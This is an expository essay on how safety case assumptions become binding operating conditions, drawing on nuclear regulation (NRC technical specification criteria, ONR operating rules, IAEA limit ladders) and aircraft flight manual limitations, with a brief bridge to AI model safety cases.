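# Turning safety case assumptions into binding operating conditions: regulated industries and AI models

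## Safety cases, assumptions and operating conditions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Organisations that run nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft write them, and regulators and buyers read them before deciding whether the system may go into service. The argument is limited to a particular use and environment because no engineer can show that a reactor or a train is safe whatever anyone does with it. It therefore makes assumptions about who will use the system, how hard, in what weather and with what training. Many of these assumptions concern the behaviour of people who did not write the safety case and may never see it.

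Regulated industries turn some of the provisos in a safety case into operating conditions, which are rules that bind a named party and govern how a system may be used. The operating rules of a British nuclear plant are one example.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites, issued a guide for its inspectors, *Safety cases*, in June 2026. According to the guide, a safety case should define its scope, including any limits to its validity from the period it covers, its assumptions or other constraints. ONR also expects the case to identify the key assumptions, the basis for each, and how sensitive the conclusions are to them.

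Writing down an assumption in a safety case does not ensure that the people who must keep it true know about it. As a lesson for the nuclear industry, ONR reproduces findings from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, in which 14 service personnel died. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to the Nimrod safety case, and operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that the original case existed. Unless another manual repeated its assumptions, the operators could have complied with them only by luck.

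### Where the assumptions sit

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram format for safety arguments that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, publishes its rules. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one, and a circle refers to a piece of evidence. Solid-headed arrows run down from each claim to whatever supports it. Hollow-headed arrows run sideways to the context, assumptions and justifications, which set out the terms on which the author makes the claim.

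The standard's running example is a factory press. The top claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in one named plant, and three context boxes refer to the press's design, its operation and the plant. One strategy then addresses each identified hazard in turn. For the hazard that the drive machinery traps an operator's hands, one claim is that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, with an inspection report cited as evidence. A second claim, that the press will halt if anyone tampers with the cage, is marked as needing more explanation.

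An assumption is drawn as an oval marked A, and SCSC defines it as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". It may concern the system, its operating context, its users or its environment. One of the standard's diagrams argues that a system is safe because every hazard has been eliminated, on the assumption that the analysts have identified all credible hazards. If they missed one, the argument fails even if every box below the assumption is correct. An assumption attached near the top also applies to everything below it without being restated. This keeps diagrams tidy, but an engineer working on a lower branch can easily overlook the assumption.

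Context boxes are harder to interpret. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, Graydon (2014) found at least three ways to read a context box labelled with a system's definition. The author may be asserting that the system as operated matches the definition, identifying which system the argument is about, or only telling the reader where to find details. Somebody has to check an assertion, because a false premise undermines the conclusion, whereas a clarification is neither true nor false. Graydon concluded that the standard, in the edition he examined, ruled out the first reading, but he also found that context serves as a set of unstated premises in a later style of safety argument. A reader of the diagram for the press therefore cannot be sure whether anyone has promised to run the plant as described, and has to search the context boxes as well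 as the ovals for provisos.

### The two premises

Without the boxes, many safety cases have the same simple form. Let C stand for everything the argument assumes about the system's use and surroundings.

1. If C holds, the risk is acceptable.
2. C holds.

Therefore the risk is acceptable.

Calculations, tests and fault analysis serve mainly to support the first premise. This premise has an exact counterpart in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), a paper on proving mathematically that a modelled system is safe. The paper calls an assumption "sufficient" for a safety property if the property can be proved once the assumption is granted. Sufficiency doesn't establish whether the assumption is true or what happens if it is false. The paper therefore adds a further property, safety relevance, which sets an upper limit on the chance that the system is still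 safe after the assumption has failed. The lower the limit, the stronger the evidence of danger when the assumption fails. This matters for rule-making too, because people will probably stop taking a rule seriously if they can break it every day without harm.

The second premise concerns the world after handover, and a crude inequality shows how much depends on it. Let p be the chance of serious harm in a year in which C holds throughout, and q the chance that C fails at some point in the year. Then

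chance of serious harm in the year ≤ p + q.

Years of analysis may reduce p to one in a million, but if nobody has examined q, the sum is no more reliable than a guess at q.

There are three ways to support the second premise. The safety case can offer evidence that C will hold, such as records of past use. The designer can build the system so that nobody can break C. Or somebody with authority can require a particular party to keep C.

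Real arguments mix these. Graydon reproduces part of an argument by Hawkins and colleagues about an insulin pump that patients might alter. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence about people, namely that the patient group is generally considered responsible and that there are no reports of tampering. They also cite checks built into the pump that would reveal tampering with high probability, though this is weaker than preventing it. The fragment includes no rule against patients opening the pump.

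### An invented bridge

In this invented example, an engineer calculates that a small bridge can carry lorries of up to 18 tonnes with an acceptable margin. C is then "no lorry heavier than 18 tonnes crosses".

The county that owns the bridge might first treat C as a traffic forecast. It weighs passing lorries for a month, finds that the heaviest is 16 tonnes, and notes that the road leads only to a dairy. This may be good evidence. Two years later the dairy switches to 26-tonne tankers. The drivers break no rule, nobody tells the county, and the safety case stays the same. The county would have found out if it had kept weighing lorries. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) reports broad agreement among people who work on autonomous systems that monitoring should bridge this gap between design-time assumptions and actual performance. UL 4600, a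 safety standard for autonomous products, requires indicators that detect potential violations of the safety claims.

Next the county tries design and hangs a steel beam across the road at 2.5 metres. Most heavy lorries are too tall to pass, whether or not their drivers read or obey a sign. But because the beam restricts height, a low flatbed stacked with steel plate can pass underneath at 24 tonnes, while an empty 7-tonne furniture van has to turn round. The beam ensures only that nothing taller than 2.5 metres crosses, so the county still needs evidence that height is a fair guide to weight. A gate wired to a scale would come closer to making a breach impossible, as long as the scale stayed accurate and nobody propped the gate open.

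Finally, the county orders that no vehicle heavier than 18 tonnes may cross the bridge. The order binds drivers and hauliers, so the 26-tonne tanker would now break it by crossing. A scale in the approach road weighs every vehicle. If an overweight vehicle crosses, the driver pays a fine and the county closes the bridge until an inspector has examined the deck.

A rule doesn't make C true. It supports the second premise only if people obey it, so the county still relies on a forecast, and it gains very little if it puts up the sign and does nothing more. But the rule changes the evidence the county needs. The county now has to know how often drivers break the limit, which it can learn from the scale records, instead of having to predict the dairy's business plans. A breach also triggers a response on the day it happens, which may be years before the deck cracks.

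The rule must also match the calculation. If the engineer assumed a single lorry on the span, two 15-tonne lorries could meet in the middle while obeying the sign, and the safety argument would no longer hold. Either the first premise has to cover that case or the order has to allow only one lorry at a time.

### The four parts of an operating condition

The county's order has the four parts that define an operating condition: a statement of what must hold, a party bound to keep it, a way to check that it holds, and a consequence for breach. The consequence includes both a penalty for the party, here the fine, and a required change to the system, here the closure. If the county removed the scale, the order would still bind drivers, but nobody would know whether they complied. The sign would be only advisory without the fine and the closure.

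A close relative of this definition appears in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world. For each condition monitored in operation it calls for five entries:

- the assumption or constraint;
- the signal used to assess it, and how often that signal updates;
- the threshold that marks loss of validity;
- the required response and its deadline;
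- the authority that confirms or resolves the event.

This list covers checking and response more precisely than the four parts do. It adds a deadline, which matters because detecting a breach achieves nothing if the response comes after it is no longer feasible to intervene safely. But the list has no entry for the party that must meet the condition, such as the haulier who keeps the tanker off the bridge. That party has a different job from the authority that resolves an event.

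Several other kinds of statement are easy to confuse with operating conditions. "Lorries heavier than 18 tonnes will not use this road" is a prediction, and nobody is in breach if it turns out to be false. "The deck shall carry an 18-tonne lorry" is a design requirement, which the builder must meet before the bridge opens, whereas an operating condition binds someone for as long as the bridge is in use. A sign that reads "weak bridge" is a warning, which leaves drivers to decide whether to cross.

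Operating instructions come closest to operating conditions. "Stop on the scale, wait for the green light, cross in low gear" tells the driver how to cross, and a driver who ignores the gear instruction can still comply with the weight limit. ONR lists operating rules, operating instructions and training requirements as separate outputs of a safety case. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which the 2026 guide replaced, describes the instructions as the means of implementing the limits and conditions. Keeping the two separate lets a plant rewrite a clumsy instruction without changing the limit that the safety argument depends on.

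### Assumptions that cannot become rules

An assumption can become an operating condition only if some party's conduct determines whether it is true and that party is able to comply with the condition. Three difficult cases show how these requirements apply.

The safety case for a riverside chemical store might assume that floodwater never rises above five metres (again an invented figure). Rules can't control the river, so the second premise has to rest on evidence, such as flood records, or on design, such as a higher floor. Rules can still bind people, and the owner could order staff to empty the store whenever the river gauge reads four metres. But that replaces the old assumption with a new one, that either the water stays below five metres or the store is empty when it gets there. The engineer then has to redo the first premise for the new assumption, and show that staff can empty the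 store in the time the river takes to rise the last metre. The flood estimate also needs periodic review. ONR expects a safety case to detail emerging threats that could apply in a facility's lifetime, and gives climate change as an example.

Modelling simplifications fail the test for a different reason. In an example from SCSC, a claimed failure rate below one in a million per year depends on the assumption that no single cause can disable several components at once (a common-mode failure). An operator cannot comply with that assumption. It concerns whether the calculation is credible, so it belongs to the first premise, and the way to resolve doubts about it is to look for shared causes. But the same kind of fault analysis may also assume a number of operating hours per year, which an owner can cap with a rule and check with a meter. Some simplifications also contain a hidden assumption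 about use. If the bridge engineer modelled every lorry as standing still, a lorry that hits a bump at speed presses harder on the deck than the model allows. The engineer can add a margin for this, or the county can post a speed limit.

Human reaction time is the hardest of these cases because it formally meets the four-part definition. Suppose a crane's safety case assumes that the operator presses the stop button within five seconds of an alarm. An employer can write that as a rule, bind the operator to it, check it against the alarm log and discipline anyone who takes eight seconds. But a tired operator who takes eight seconds is not choosing to break the rule, and the threat of discipline won't make tired people quick. The employer can control how long shifts last, how often operators do timed drills and whether anyone leaves the controls unattended. Rules on those things can bind the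 employer, and they make a five-second response more likely without guaranteeing it, so the safety case still needs measurements from real operators. According to ONR, poorly substantiated claims about operators' ability to act in time are a typical symptom of a weak safety case. Aircraft designers face the same difficulty when they make assumptions about pilots' reactions.

For an AI model, the system that a safety case must argue is safe includes the tools the model can use and the environment it runs in, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a model will often have many users, who use it in open-ended ways. The question is therefore which assumptions about that use any named party could be required to uphold, and would be able to.

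## Choosing and writing operating limits for nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have been choosing which assumptions to turn into rules since the 1960s. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor based on the licensee's safety analysis report. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, describes a standard report of seventeen chapters. Chapter 16 is for the technical specifications, which are attached to the licence and list the reactor's limits and the equipment, checks and responses required.

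The manual also gives the simplest case of an assumption becoming a rule. If the analysis assumes a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch in the reactor coolant system, the specifications require the licensee to keep the pressure at or below that figure.

A safety analysis contains too many figures for control-room staff to watch them all closely. The American regulator selects some of them for the licence. The British regulator treats every limit in the safety case as binding and expects the licensee to give the most important ones the most attention.

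### How the United States came to need criteria

The Atomic Energy Act requires reactor licences to include technical specifications. Since December 1968, section 50.36 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical specifications*, has governed their content. Under this rule, the specifications must follow from the analysis in the safety analysis report, and the Commission may add others it finds appropriate. For many years the rule gave no clear test for what could be left out. Under a clause still in force, if a licence designates no technical specifications, the entire safety analysis report counts as technical specifications.

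From 1969, according to the NRC (Federal Register, 1995), technical specifications grew to include essentially all of its other requirements for running a reactor, along with those drawn from the safety analysis. A licensee cannot change a technical specification without the NRC's prior approval, so changing any of the added items required a licence amendment, and the number of applications rose several-fold. The NRC concluded that the growth in specifications and applications had diverted its staff and licensees from the more important requirements, with an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety".

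In 1982 the NRC proposed dividing the specifications into two groups. The more important ones would have stayed in the licence, and licensees could have changed most of the others without asking first. The NRC shelved the plan, partly because it had trouble defining how to divide them. An NRC task group and an industry committee then both recommended criteria for deciding which limits should stay in the licence. The NRC's interim *Commission Policy Statement on Technical Specification Improvements for Nuclear Power Reactors* (1987) set out three. A final statement in July 1993 added a fourth, and in 1995 the NRC wrote all four into section 50.36. Existing plants did not have to adopt them, but licensees that did could apply to move any limit that met none of the four from the licence into documents they controlled.

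### The four criteria

The criteria govern limiting conditions for operation, each of which states the lowest equipment capability or performance with which a reactor may run. Some of their vocabulary needs explaining. A design basis accident is one that the designers must show the plant can withstand, and a transient is a lesser disturbance, such as a sudden change in pressure. The fission product barriers are the layers that keep radioactive material from escaping, beginning with the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. Under section 50.36 there must be a limiting condition for each item that meets at least one of these criteria:

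1. It is an installed instrument that detects, and indicates in the control room, a significant abnormal degradation of the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant under pressure.
2. It is a process variable, design feature or operating restriction that forms an initial condition of the analysis of a design basis accident or transient in which a barrier fails or comes under challenge.
3. It is equipment on the "primary success path", which acts to mitigate such an accident or transient.
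4. It is equipment that operating experience or probabilistic risk assessment (a calculation of how often combinations of failures would cause an accident) has shown to be significant to public health and safety.

Criterion 2 turns assumptions into rules most directly. To analyze a pipe break, for example, an analyst assumes the reactor's power, pressure and water level at the moment of the break and calculates how hot the fuel becomes. If the reactor is running at a higher power than assumed, the fuel may become hotter than predicted, so the result covers only a plant that was within the assumed starting values when the accident began. Because a pipe could break at any moment, operators can keep the analysis applicable only by holding the plant within those values at all times.

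The NRC explained its reasoning in its 1993 policy statement (enclosed in Grimes, 1994). The NRC presumes that the risk to the public is acceptably low as long as the variables stay within their established values. A process variable falls under Criterion 2 only if the analysis uses a specific value or range for it as a bound and the plant monitors and controls it while producing power. But the NRC also included characteristics that no control-room instrument displays, such as the moderator temperature coefficient, a measure of how the chain reaction responds as the surrounding water warms.

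Criterion 2 also covers features and restrictions that rule out accidents nobody has analysed, such as limits on combinations of pressure and temperature. Without them, the plant could enter a condition that the safety analysis report does not cover, and even a report with no errors would not show that the plant was safe in that condition.

Criterion 3 deals with assumptions about equipment on the primary success path. This path is the sequence of equipment that the analysis relies on to keep an accident within acceptable bounds, along with whatever powers or triggers that equipment. The NRC left out backups, so safety valves that only back up another set of relief valves during a cold shutdown do not qualify. The NRC manual describes an instrument that stops the turbine and the feedwater pumps when the water in the reactor is too high. It has a limiting condition because the analysis relies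 on it to end one of the analysed transients, a feedwater fault that pours too much cold water into the reactor, even though it looks like protection for the turbine. Only three of the devices that can block the withdrawal of control rods met any of the criteria, and the licensee's own manual covers the others.

Criterion 1 is limited to instruments that warn staff of a leak from the coolant system. Such a leak may be the first sign of a much larger break, and a prompt warning gives staff time to fix the leak or shut down. The NRC excluded instruments that only help find where the leak is coming from.

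Criterion 4 was the contested one. The NRC named four systems that met it, including one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid if the control rods fail to go in. It said that plant-specific risk assessments had exposed weaknesses that the standard accident analyses did not fully capture. In 1995 an industry commenter objected that the criterion went beyond the legal standard of adequate protection, and wanted the NRC to wait until both sides agreed on a threshold. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had also asked for a more detailed definition of "significant". The NRC went ahead with the criterion and promised to issue guidelines later.

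Under the 1993 policy, a risk calculation could bring an item into the specifications, but a reassuring calculation could not by itself remove a limit that met one of the first three criteria. The removal also had to be supported by a deterministic review, which follows specified accidents through without relying on how unlikely they are. This restriction seems sensible because risk calculations depend on analysts having thought of the right combinations of failures.

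### Every limit in the British safety case

British nuclear sites operate under licences with standard conditions. Licence Condition 23, reproduced in Trimble (2004), *Control of Operations in the Nuclear Industry*, requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The safety case must demonstrate that the operation is safe and identify "the conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety", known in the licence as operating rules.

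ONR's guide for inspectors, *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, says the condition applies to every limit and condition in the safety case, explicit or implicit, whether or not the licensee has labelled it an operating rule. Leaving a limit off the official list therefore does not exempt it from the condition, although ONR does not prosecute every breach.

ONR sorts operating rules into overlapping categories. Some rules limit temperature or power, some require a minimum amount of working equipment or number of staff, and some set the point at which an automatic system acts. Others capture underlying assumptions to keep them valid in practice. ONR's example is a figure assumed in the risk assessment for how often staff carry out a task or how long it takes.

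Suppose the assessment assumes that a crane lifts a heavy flask over a storage pond 50 times a year. If staff make 80 lifts a year, the yearly chance of a dropped flask is 60 per cent higher than the assessment allowed, even if they carry out each lift correctly. A cap on lifts seems to fit none of the four American criteria, because the number of lifts is not a starting condition of any one accident and Criterion 4 covers only equipment.

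Trimble, then a principal inspector of nuclear installations, gives a comparable example from nuclear chemical plants, where most operations have a rule about feedstock, the material that goes into the process. He concedes that this rule does not strictly follow the usual method, in which analysts start from a possible fault and work out the limit that guards against it. Analysts assume a particular feedstock when they analyse the faults. That assumption becomes an operating rule because changing the feedstock would invalidate the analysis behind all the other rules.

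ONR does not require licensees to write rules for limits that the plant physically cannot exceed, or to repeat duties that the law already imposes. Inspectors should challenge any rule that serves a commercial target, and closely examine any that managers introduced without support from the safety case. Each rule should be traceable to the part of the safety case it came from, a link that people in the industry sometimes call the "golden thread".

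Whether a fault needs an operating rule also depends on how likely it is and how much harm it could cause. In the practice Trimble describes, inspectors expect a rule for faults that might begin more than once in a thousand years and could expose people to more than the legal dose limit. They do not usually expect one for faults that would begin less than once in 100,000 years and keep the dose below the limit. Between the two, they decide case by case.

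The word "implicit" causes a practical difficulty because ONR also wants operating rules written so that control-room staff can demonstrate compliance and readily spot a breach. Staff can do neither if a limit exists only as an unstated premise of a calculation. The wide scope of Condition 23 is probably most useful for pressing the licensee to find such premises and write them down. Until the licensee does so, the staff are in much the same position as the Nimrod operators.

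### The ladder of limits

After choosing an assumption, whoever writes the limit must decide what quantity to limit and where to set the number. Often no instrument directly shows the quantity that matters for safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that states may use in their own regulations. An annex to its *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) works through an example for a pressurised water reactor.

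In the example, the safety limit is the cladding temperature above which significant amounts of radioactive material may escape from the fuel. The plant monitors the temperature of the coolant instead. The safety analysis report has established which coolant temperature corresponds to each cladding temperature, so the lower limits can refer to the coolant. As with the height beam on the invented bridge, the limits on coolant protect the cladding only while the correspondence holds.

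IAEA arranges the limits as a ladder. At the bottom is the range of steady operation, where the control system or the staff normally keep the temperature. Next come an alarm setting, an operational limit, a safety system setting at which automatic protection acts, and finally the safety limit. The temperature can take four courses:

- It rises out of the steady range, the alarm sounds, and staff bring it back before it reaches the operational limit.
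- It passes the operational limit, but staff correct it before the automatic protection acts.
- It reaches the safety system setting and the protection acts. The temperature goes on rising for a short time, because the system takes time to have an effect, and then turns before the safety limit. Even so, IAEA does not exclude some local damage to fuel.
- In an accident more severe than the plant was designed for, it passes the safety limit.

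The gaps between the rungs follow from these delays. Let L be the coolant temperature equivalent to the safety limit, r the fastest rise in any accident within the design, and d the delay before the protection takes effect. Let e be the largest amount by which the instruments might read too low. The protection acts in time if

safety system setting ≤ L − (r × d) − e.

Trimble describes the first part of this subtraction for operating rules in general, and notes that it can be calculated very simply from the rate of change and the response time. The last term is the allowance for measurement error. ONR asks for margins that cover random error, the slow drift of instruments and the effect of delays between readings. Without these margins, a plant could appear to comply while in breach.

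With invented figures, let L be 340 °C, the fastest rise 2 degrees a second, the delay 3 seconds and the instrument error 2 degrees. The setting can then be no higher than 340 − 6 − 2 = 332 °C. A cautious engineer might build the ladder like this:

| Level | Coolant temperature (invented) | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the steady range | 320 °C | Normal control keeps the temperature below this |
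| Alarm setting | 323 °C | An alarm calls on staff to act |
| Operational limit | 326 °C | The plant is in breach, and staff must correct it |
| Safety system setting | 330 °C | The reactor shuts down automatically |
| Equivalent of the safety limit | 340 °C | Serious release from the fuel is possible |

If a minor fault makes the temperature rise by half a degree a minute, staff have six minutes between the alarm and the operational limit, and another eight before the reactor shuts down automatically. ONR expects evidence that people can complete the required action in the time available. The 3 degrees between the steady range and the alarm keep ordinary fluctuations from setting off the alarm so often that people stop responding to it.

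Under the American rule, if a plant fails to meet a limiting condition, the licensee must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications permit. If the plant exceeds a safety limit, the licensee must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the Commission authorises the restart. The IAEA advises setting safety limits conservatively enough that exceeding a single one does not lead to unacceptable consequences. Trimble compares the limit to a fence set back from a slope. Someone who climbs over the fence may not fall, but moving it closer to the edge requires more analysis or research.

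A power station earns more when its coolant is hotter, so its margins are generally small, and according to Trimble, inspectors spend a great deal of time on them. A chemical plant, by contrast, gains nothing by keeping a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid close to boiling point.

### One, two and four canisters

The ladder also works for quantities counted in whole numbers. ONR's example is a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which people handle dangerous material through built-in gloves. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction. The analysis shows that the glovebox can safely hold four canisters of plutonium, but nobody can demonstrate that a fifth would be safe.

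ONR sets the safety limit at four canisters. The rule for normal operation allows only one at a time, provided the work never needs more. Safety measures must also keep the number present to two or fewer, to protect against foreseeable mistakes.

The everyday rule is thus much stricter than the assumption behind it. The safety argument depends on there being no more than four canisters, but staff must keep to no more than one. Someone who wrongly brings in a second canister breaks the rule but does not make the safety argument false, so the licensee learns of a weakness in its controls while there is still room for error.

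ONR's proviso helps people take the stricter rule seriously. When a job needs only one canister, a one-canister rule doesn't get in the way of the work, so people have little reason to break it. If the job regularly needed two, they would be tempted to break the rule every day.

ONR would normally give the limits of one and two canisters the highest grade of importance. The safety limit of four may get a lower grade, because the glovebox would come near it only in extreme conditions.

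Some plants have no room for these margins. If the analysis shows that two canisters may be safe but cannot justify a third, the middle limit and the safety limit are both two. The licensee must then show that enough other layers of protection remain.

The wording of a limit matters as much as its value. Whether plutonium is safe depends on factors including its mass, its arrangement and the materials around it. A rule could state all of these in a formula, but ONR prefers a limit on the number of containers of a named type in a named glovebox, which a worker can check by looking. That limit is the operating rule, and the procedure for moving containers in and out is an operating instruction.

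### Four feed pumps, and what to do with three

Equipment limits, unlike those for the canisters, must allow for maintenance. If a rule required four working pumps at all times, every pump repair would force the plant to shut down. Technical specifications therefore include action statements, which state what the licensee must do, and by when, if a limit is not met. The NRC manual shows their modern layout, with one column each for the condition, the required action and the completion time. British nuclear power plants have generally adopted the same approach, beginning with Sizewell B, and ONR still treats the resulting limits as operating rules.

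In ONR's example, normal operation requires all four emergency feed pumps. For planned maintenance, the specifications may allow three for a limited period, perhaps 24 hours. They may also require other measures, such as a cap on reactor power or more frequent checks on other systems. They may allow two pumps for a shorter period, under further conditions. If the licensee cannot return to a safer state in time, it must carry out a controlled shutdown.

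Immediately shutting down a reactor disturbs the plant and adds to the operators' workload, so it may not be the safer choice. The licensee has to weigh the risk of shutting down against the risk of running for a while with one pump fewer.

The time allowed shrinks as pumps drop out because the added risk builds up faster. That risk is roughly the increase in the yearly chance of a serious accident, multiplied by the fraction of a year that the increase lasts. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance is 1 in 100,000 a year with four pumps working, 5 in 100,000 with three and 50 in 100,000 with two. A day with three pumps then adds a risk of about 1 in 9 million. With two pumps, the plant reaches the same added risk in about two hours.

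The risk from repeated outages also adds up. Ten such days with three pumps would raise the risk for the year by about 11 per cent, so the IAEA wants licensees to assess the cumulative effect of these periods as well as each one alone. It also advises them to set shorter periods than the risk calculation would permit. It wants stricter equipment requirements for starting a plant after a shutdown than for keeping it running, because the licensee can delay startup until the repair is done.

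The safety case must account for this flexibility. Trimble notes that the accident analysis behind operating rules assumes the worst plant state the rules permit, including any equipment they allow to be out of service. If the analysis assumed four working pumps but the rules allowed operation with three, an accident while one pump was under maintenance would fall outside the analysis even though nobody had broken a rule.

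No one writing action statements can foresee every combination of failures, so the standard American specifications contain a general rule for cases in which the licensee cannot meet a limit or its action statement, or in which no statement covers the situation. The IAEA similarly recommends that staff bring the plant to a safe state without delay if they do not understand its condition or cannot tell whether it is within its limits.

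### Checks and reasons

A surveillance requirement is a scheduled test, calibration or inspection that shows whether the licensee is complying with a limit. The IAEA recommends one for every limit, with written pass criteria, and bases its frequency on how important the equipment is and how reliable it has been. The licensee should also have people other than the operating staff verify compliance regularly.

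The control rods of a boiling water reactor are an example of how periodic tests and continuous monitoring complement each other. The accident analysis assumes that the rods go into the core within a certain time in an emergency. Wear and age can affect that time, so the specifications limit it and the licensee tests it periodically. The rods might slow down unnoticed between tests. A separate limit covers the accumulators, the pressurised devices that help to drive the rods in, and instruments monitor those continuously.

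Inspectors have disagreed about retrospective compliance checks. Trimble saw no point in a rule if compliance could be shown only by a calculation after the event. In its guide, ONR prefers continuous monitoring where this is reasonably practicable, but accepts retrospective checks if the safety case justifies them. Its example is the calculation of gas pressure inside fuel pins from records of recent operation. Trimble's objection is strongest where a breach could do harm within hours, and weaker for a quantity that builds up over months, because there is time to act on a late result.

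A missed test is different from a failed one. The NRC manual describes a grace period for tests delayed by unforeseen circumstances. If staff find they have missed a test altogether, they may do it late without declaring the equipment out of service, as long as they evaluate and manage the risk. This relief does not cover tests that have never been performed.

Each limit also needs a written justification. The IAEA wants this to give the reason for the limit and any relevant background, and to be readily available, for example in the control room. American specifications come with a companion volume called the bases. Under the 1993 policy, the bases should explain each number, including the completion times and the intervals between tests, and cite the licensing documents that support it. In its manual, the NRC tells readers always to consult the bases before reaching a final conclusion on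 an issue, partly because the bases may define more exactly what counts as working equipment.

By law, though, the bases are not part of the specifications, and the licensee can revise them without a licence amendment if the change raises no new safety question. This makes the explanations easy to improve, but it also leaves part of a binding limit's meaning in a text that is not binding in the same way.

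### Too many rules or too few

The NRC expected shorter specifications to make plants safer because staff would concentrate on the most important conditions and action statements would force fewer unnecessary shutdowns and power changes. Limits that met none of the criteria would move to documents that the licensee controls. Fire suppression systems, for instance, were once in the standard specifications and now come under other administrative processes. Many licensees keep relocated items in a manual laid out like the specifications, and they can revise the manual through their own controlled process without a license amendment.

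Critics thought the NRC was giving up too much control. In 1994 Grimes answered a letter from a man who feared that licensees could now change limits without applying for an amendment, which would deny the public a chance to intervene. Grimes replied that established processes would still identify the changes that needed NRC approval. That answered only part of the complaint, since the NRC would no longer have to approve every change in advance.

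A commenter on the 1995 rule raised the same worry, and added that licensees might pay less attention to safety and that the NRC would find the relocated limits harder to enforce. The NRC disagreed, but it wrote in the Federal Register that it "requires" compliance with technical specifications and only "expects" adherence to commitments in the documents that licensees control. In its 1993 statement, the NRC had accepted that those documents are not directly enforceable in the way technical specifications are, and had called this proportionate to their importance for safety.

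The commenter also disputed the claim that long specifications had harmed safety, arguing that the industry claimed to quantify the risks of nuclear power but could not quantify this one, and that "perhaps if it is unquantifiable, the alleged adverse impact does not really exist". The NRC conceded the limits of its knowledge and went ahead. In explaining the rule, it documents a rise in amendment applications but relies on judgement for both the harm to safety and the expected improvement. That judgement is plausible because attention is limited, but the same reasoning would support almost any cut to a long list of rules. The criteria are the stronger part of the NRC's case because they tie each decision to keep or move a limit to a particular accident analysis or a demonstrated risk.

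British inspectors also worry about long lists, even though Condition 23 covers every limit. ONR asks licensees to combine similar limits where a single rule will cover several related faults, and to make the most important rules the most prominent. Only a defined subset of limits triggers reports to the regulator, with thresholds high enough to avoid trivial reports of routine variation.

A short list can still contain badly written rules. Trimble warns against wording rules so tightly that staff often break them without compromising safety. If such breaches become regular, he argues, the licensee should consider whether the plant is as well protected as its analysis indicates.

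## Aircraft flight manual limitations and engine-failure diversion limits

A reactor licence binds one licensee at one site. An aircraft manufacturer sells the same design to many airlines, and the designers cannot supervise where or in what weather the airlines fly it. Each aircraft therefore needs to come with its limits, which are in the airplane flight manual. The regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approves the manual.

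*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2019), an FAA order to correct an unsafe condition in aircraft already in service, cites two rules that together make flight manual limitations binding. Section 25.1581 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the aircraft to come with a flight manual, and section 91.9 requires operators to keep to the limitations in that manual.

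### One limit from flight test to loading

The centre of gravity is the point at which an aircraft would balance. If it is too far back, the aircraft's nose becomes hard to hold steady. Under section 25.23 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Load distribution limits*, the manufacturer must establish the ranges of weight and centre of gravity within which the aircraft can fly safely. The limits may not go beyond those the manufacturer has selected, those at which it has proven the structure, or those at which it has shown that the aircraft meets each flight requirement.

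Suppose, using invented figures, that the manufacturer has shown that the structure is strong enough with the centre of gravity up to 20.6 metres behind a reference point near the nose. Test pilots have shown that the aircraft handles as the rules require up to 20.2 metres. The manufacturer selects 20.0 metres to leave some margin, so the rear limit is 20.0 metres. If an airline wanted a limit of 20.4 metres, the manufacturer would have to do more flight tests and might have to change the tail.

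Section 25.1583 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the manual to include the figure. The manual must contain the limits on weight and centre of gravity, along with loading instructions that keep the aircraft within them on the ground and in flight, including when the balance shifts as the engines burn fuel. Under section 91.9, *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* (2016), an airline that dispatches the aircraft with its centre of gravity at 20.1 metres is then in breach, even though the test pilots flew it safely at 20.2.

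Airline staff usually check the limit by calculation, using the weights and positions of the fuel, cargo and passengers. They generally use a standard average weight for each passenger, which is another assumption. If the passengers are heavier than that on average, the paperwork can show that the aircraft is within its limits when it isn't.

Other limitations arise in the same way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the permitted kinds of operation depend partly on the equipment installed, so a manufacturer that has not fitted adequate ice protection cannot offer the aircraft for flight in icing conditions. The permitted extremes of air temperature and altitude depend on what the structure, engines and equipment can tolerate. Transport Canada, whose rules closely follow the American ones, defines the maximum operating speed as one that pilots may not deliberately exceed in climb, cruise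 or descent. The word "deliberately" allows for gusts that push an aircraft over the limit, so the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft can survive somewhat higher speeds. This leaves a gap like those in the nuclear ladder of limits.

Some limitations follow the same reasoning but are unrelated to safety. Under section 38.23 of the Code of Federal Regulations, if a manufacturer establishes an aircraft's fuel efficiency at a weight below its maximum certificated take-off weight, the lower weight becomes an operating limitation.

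### What in the manual is binding

A flight manual also contains information that pilots need but that isn't a limitation. The FAA's draft guidance, *AC 25.1581-1A*, lists separate rules for operating limitations, operating procedures and performance information. A procedure might give the steps for restarting an engine. Performance information might include how much runway the aircraft needs at a given weight and temperature.

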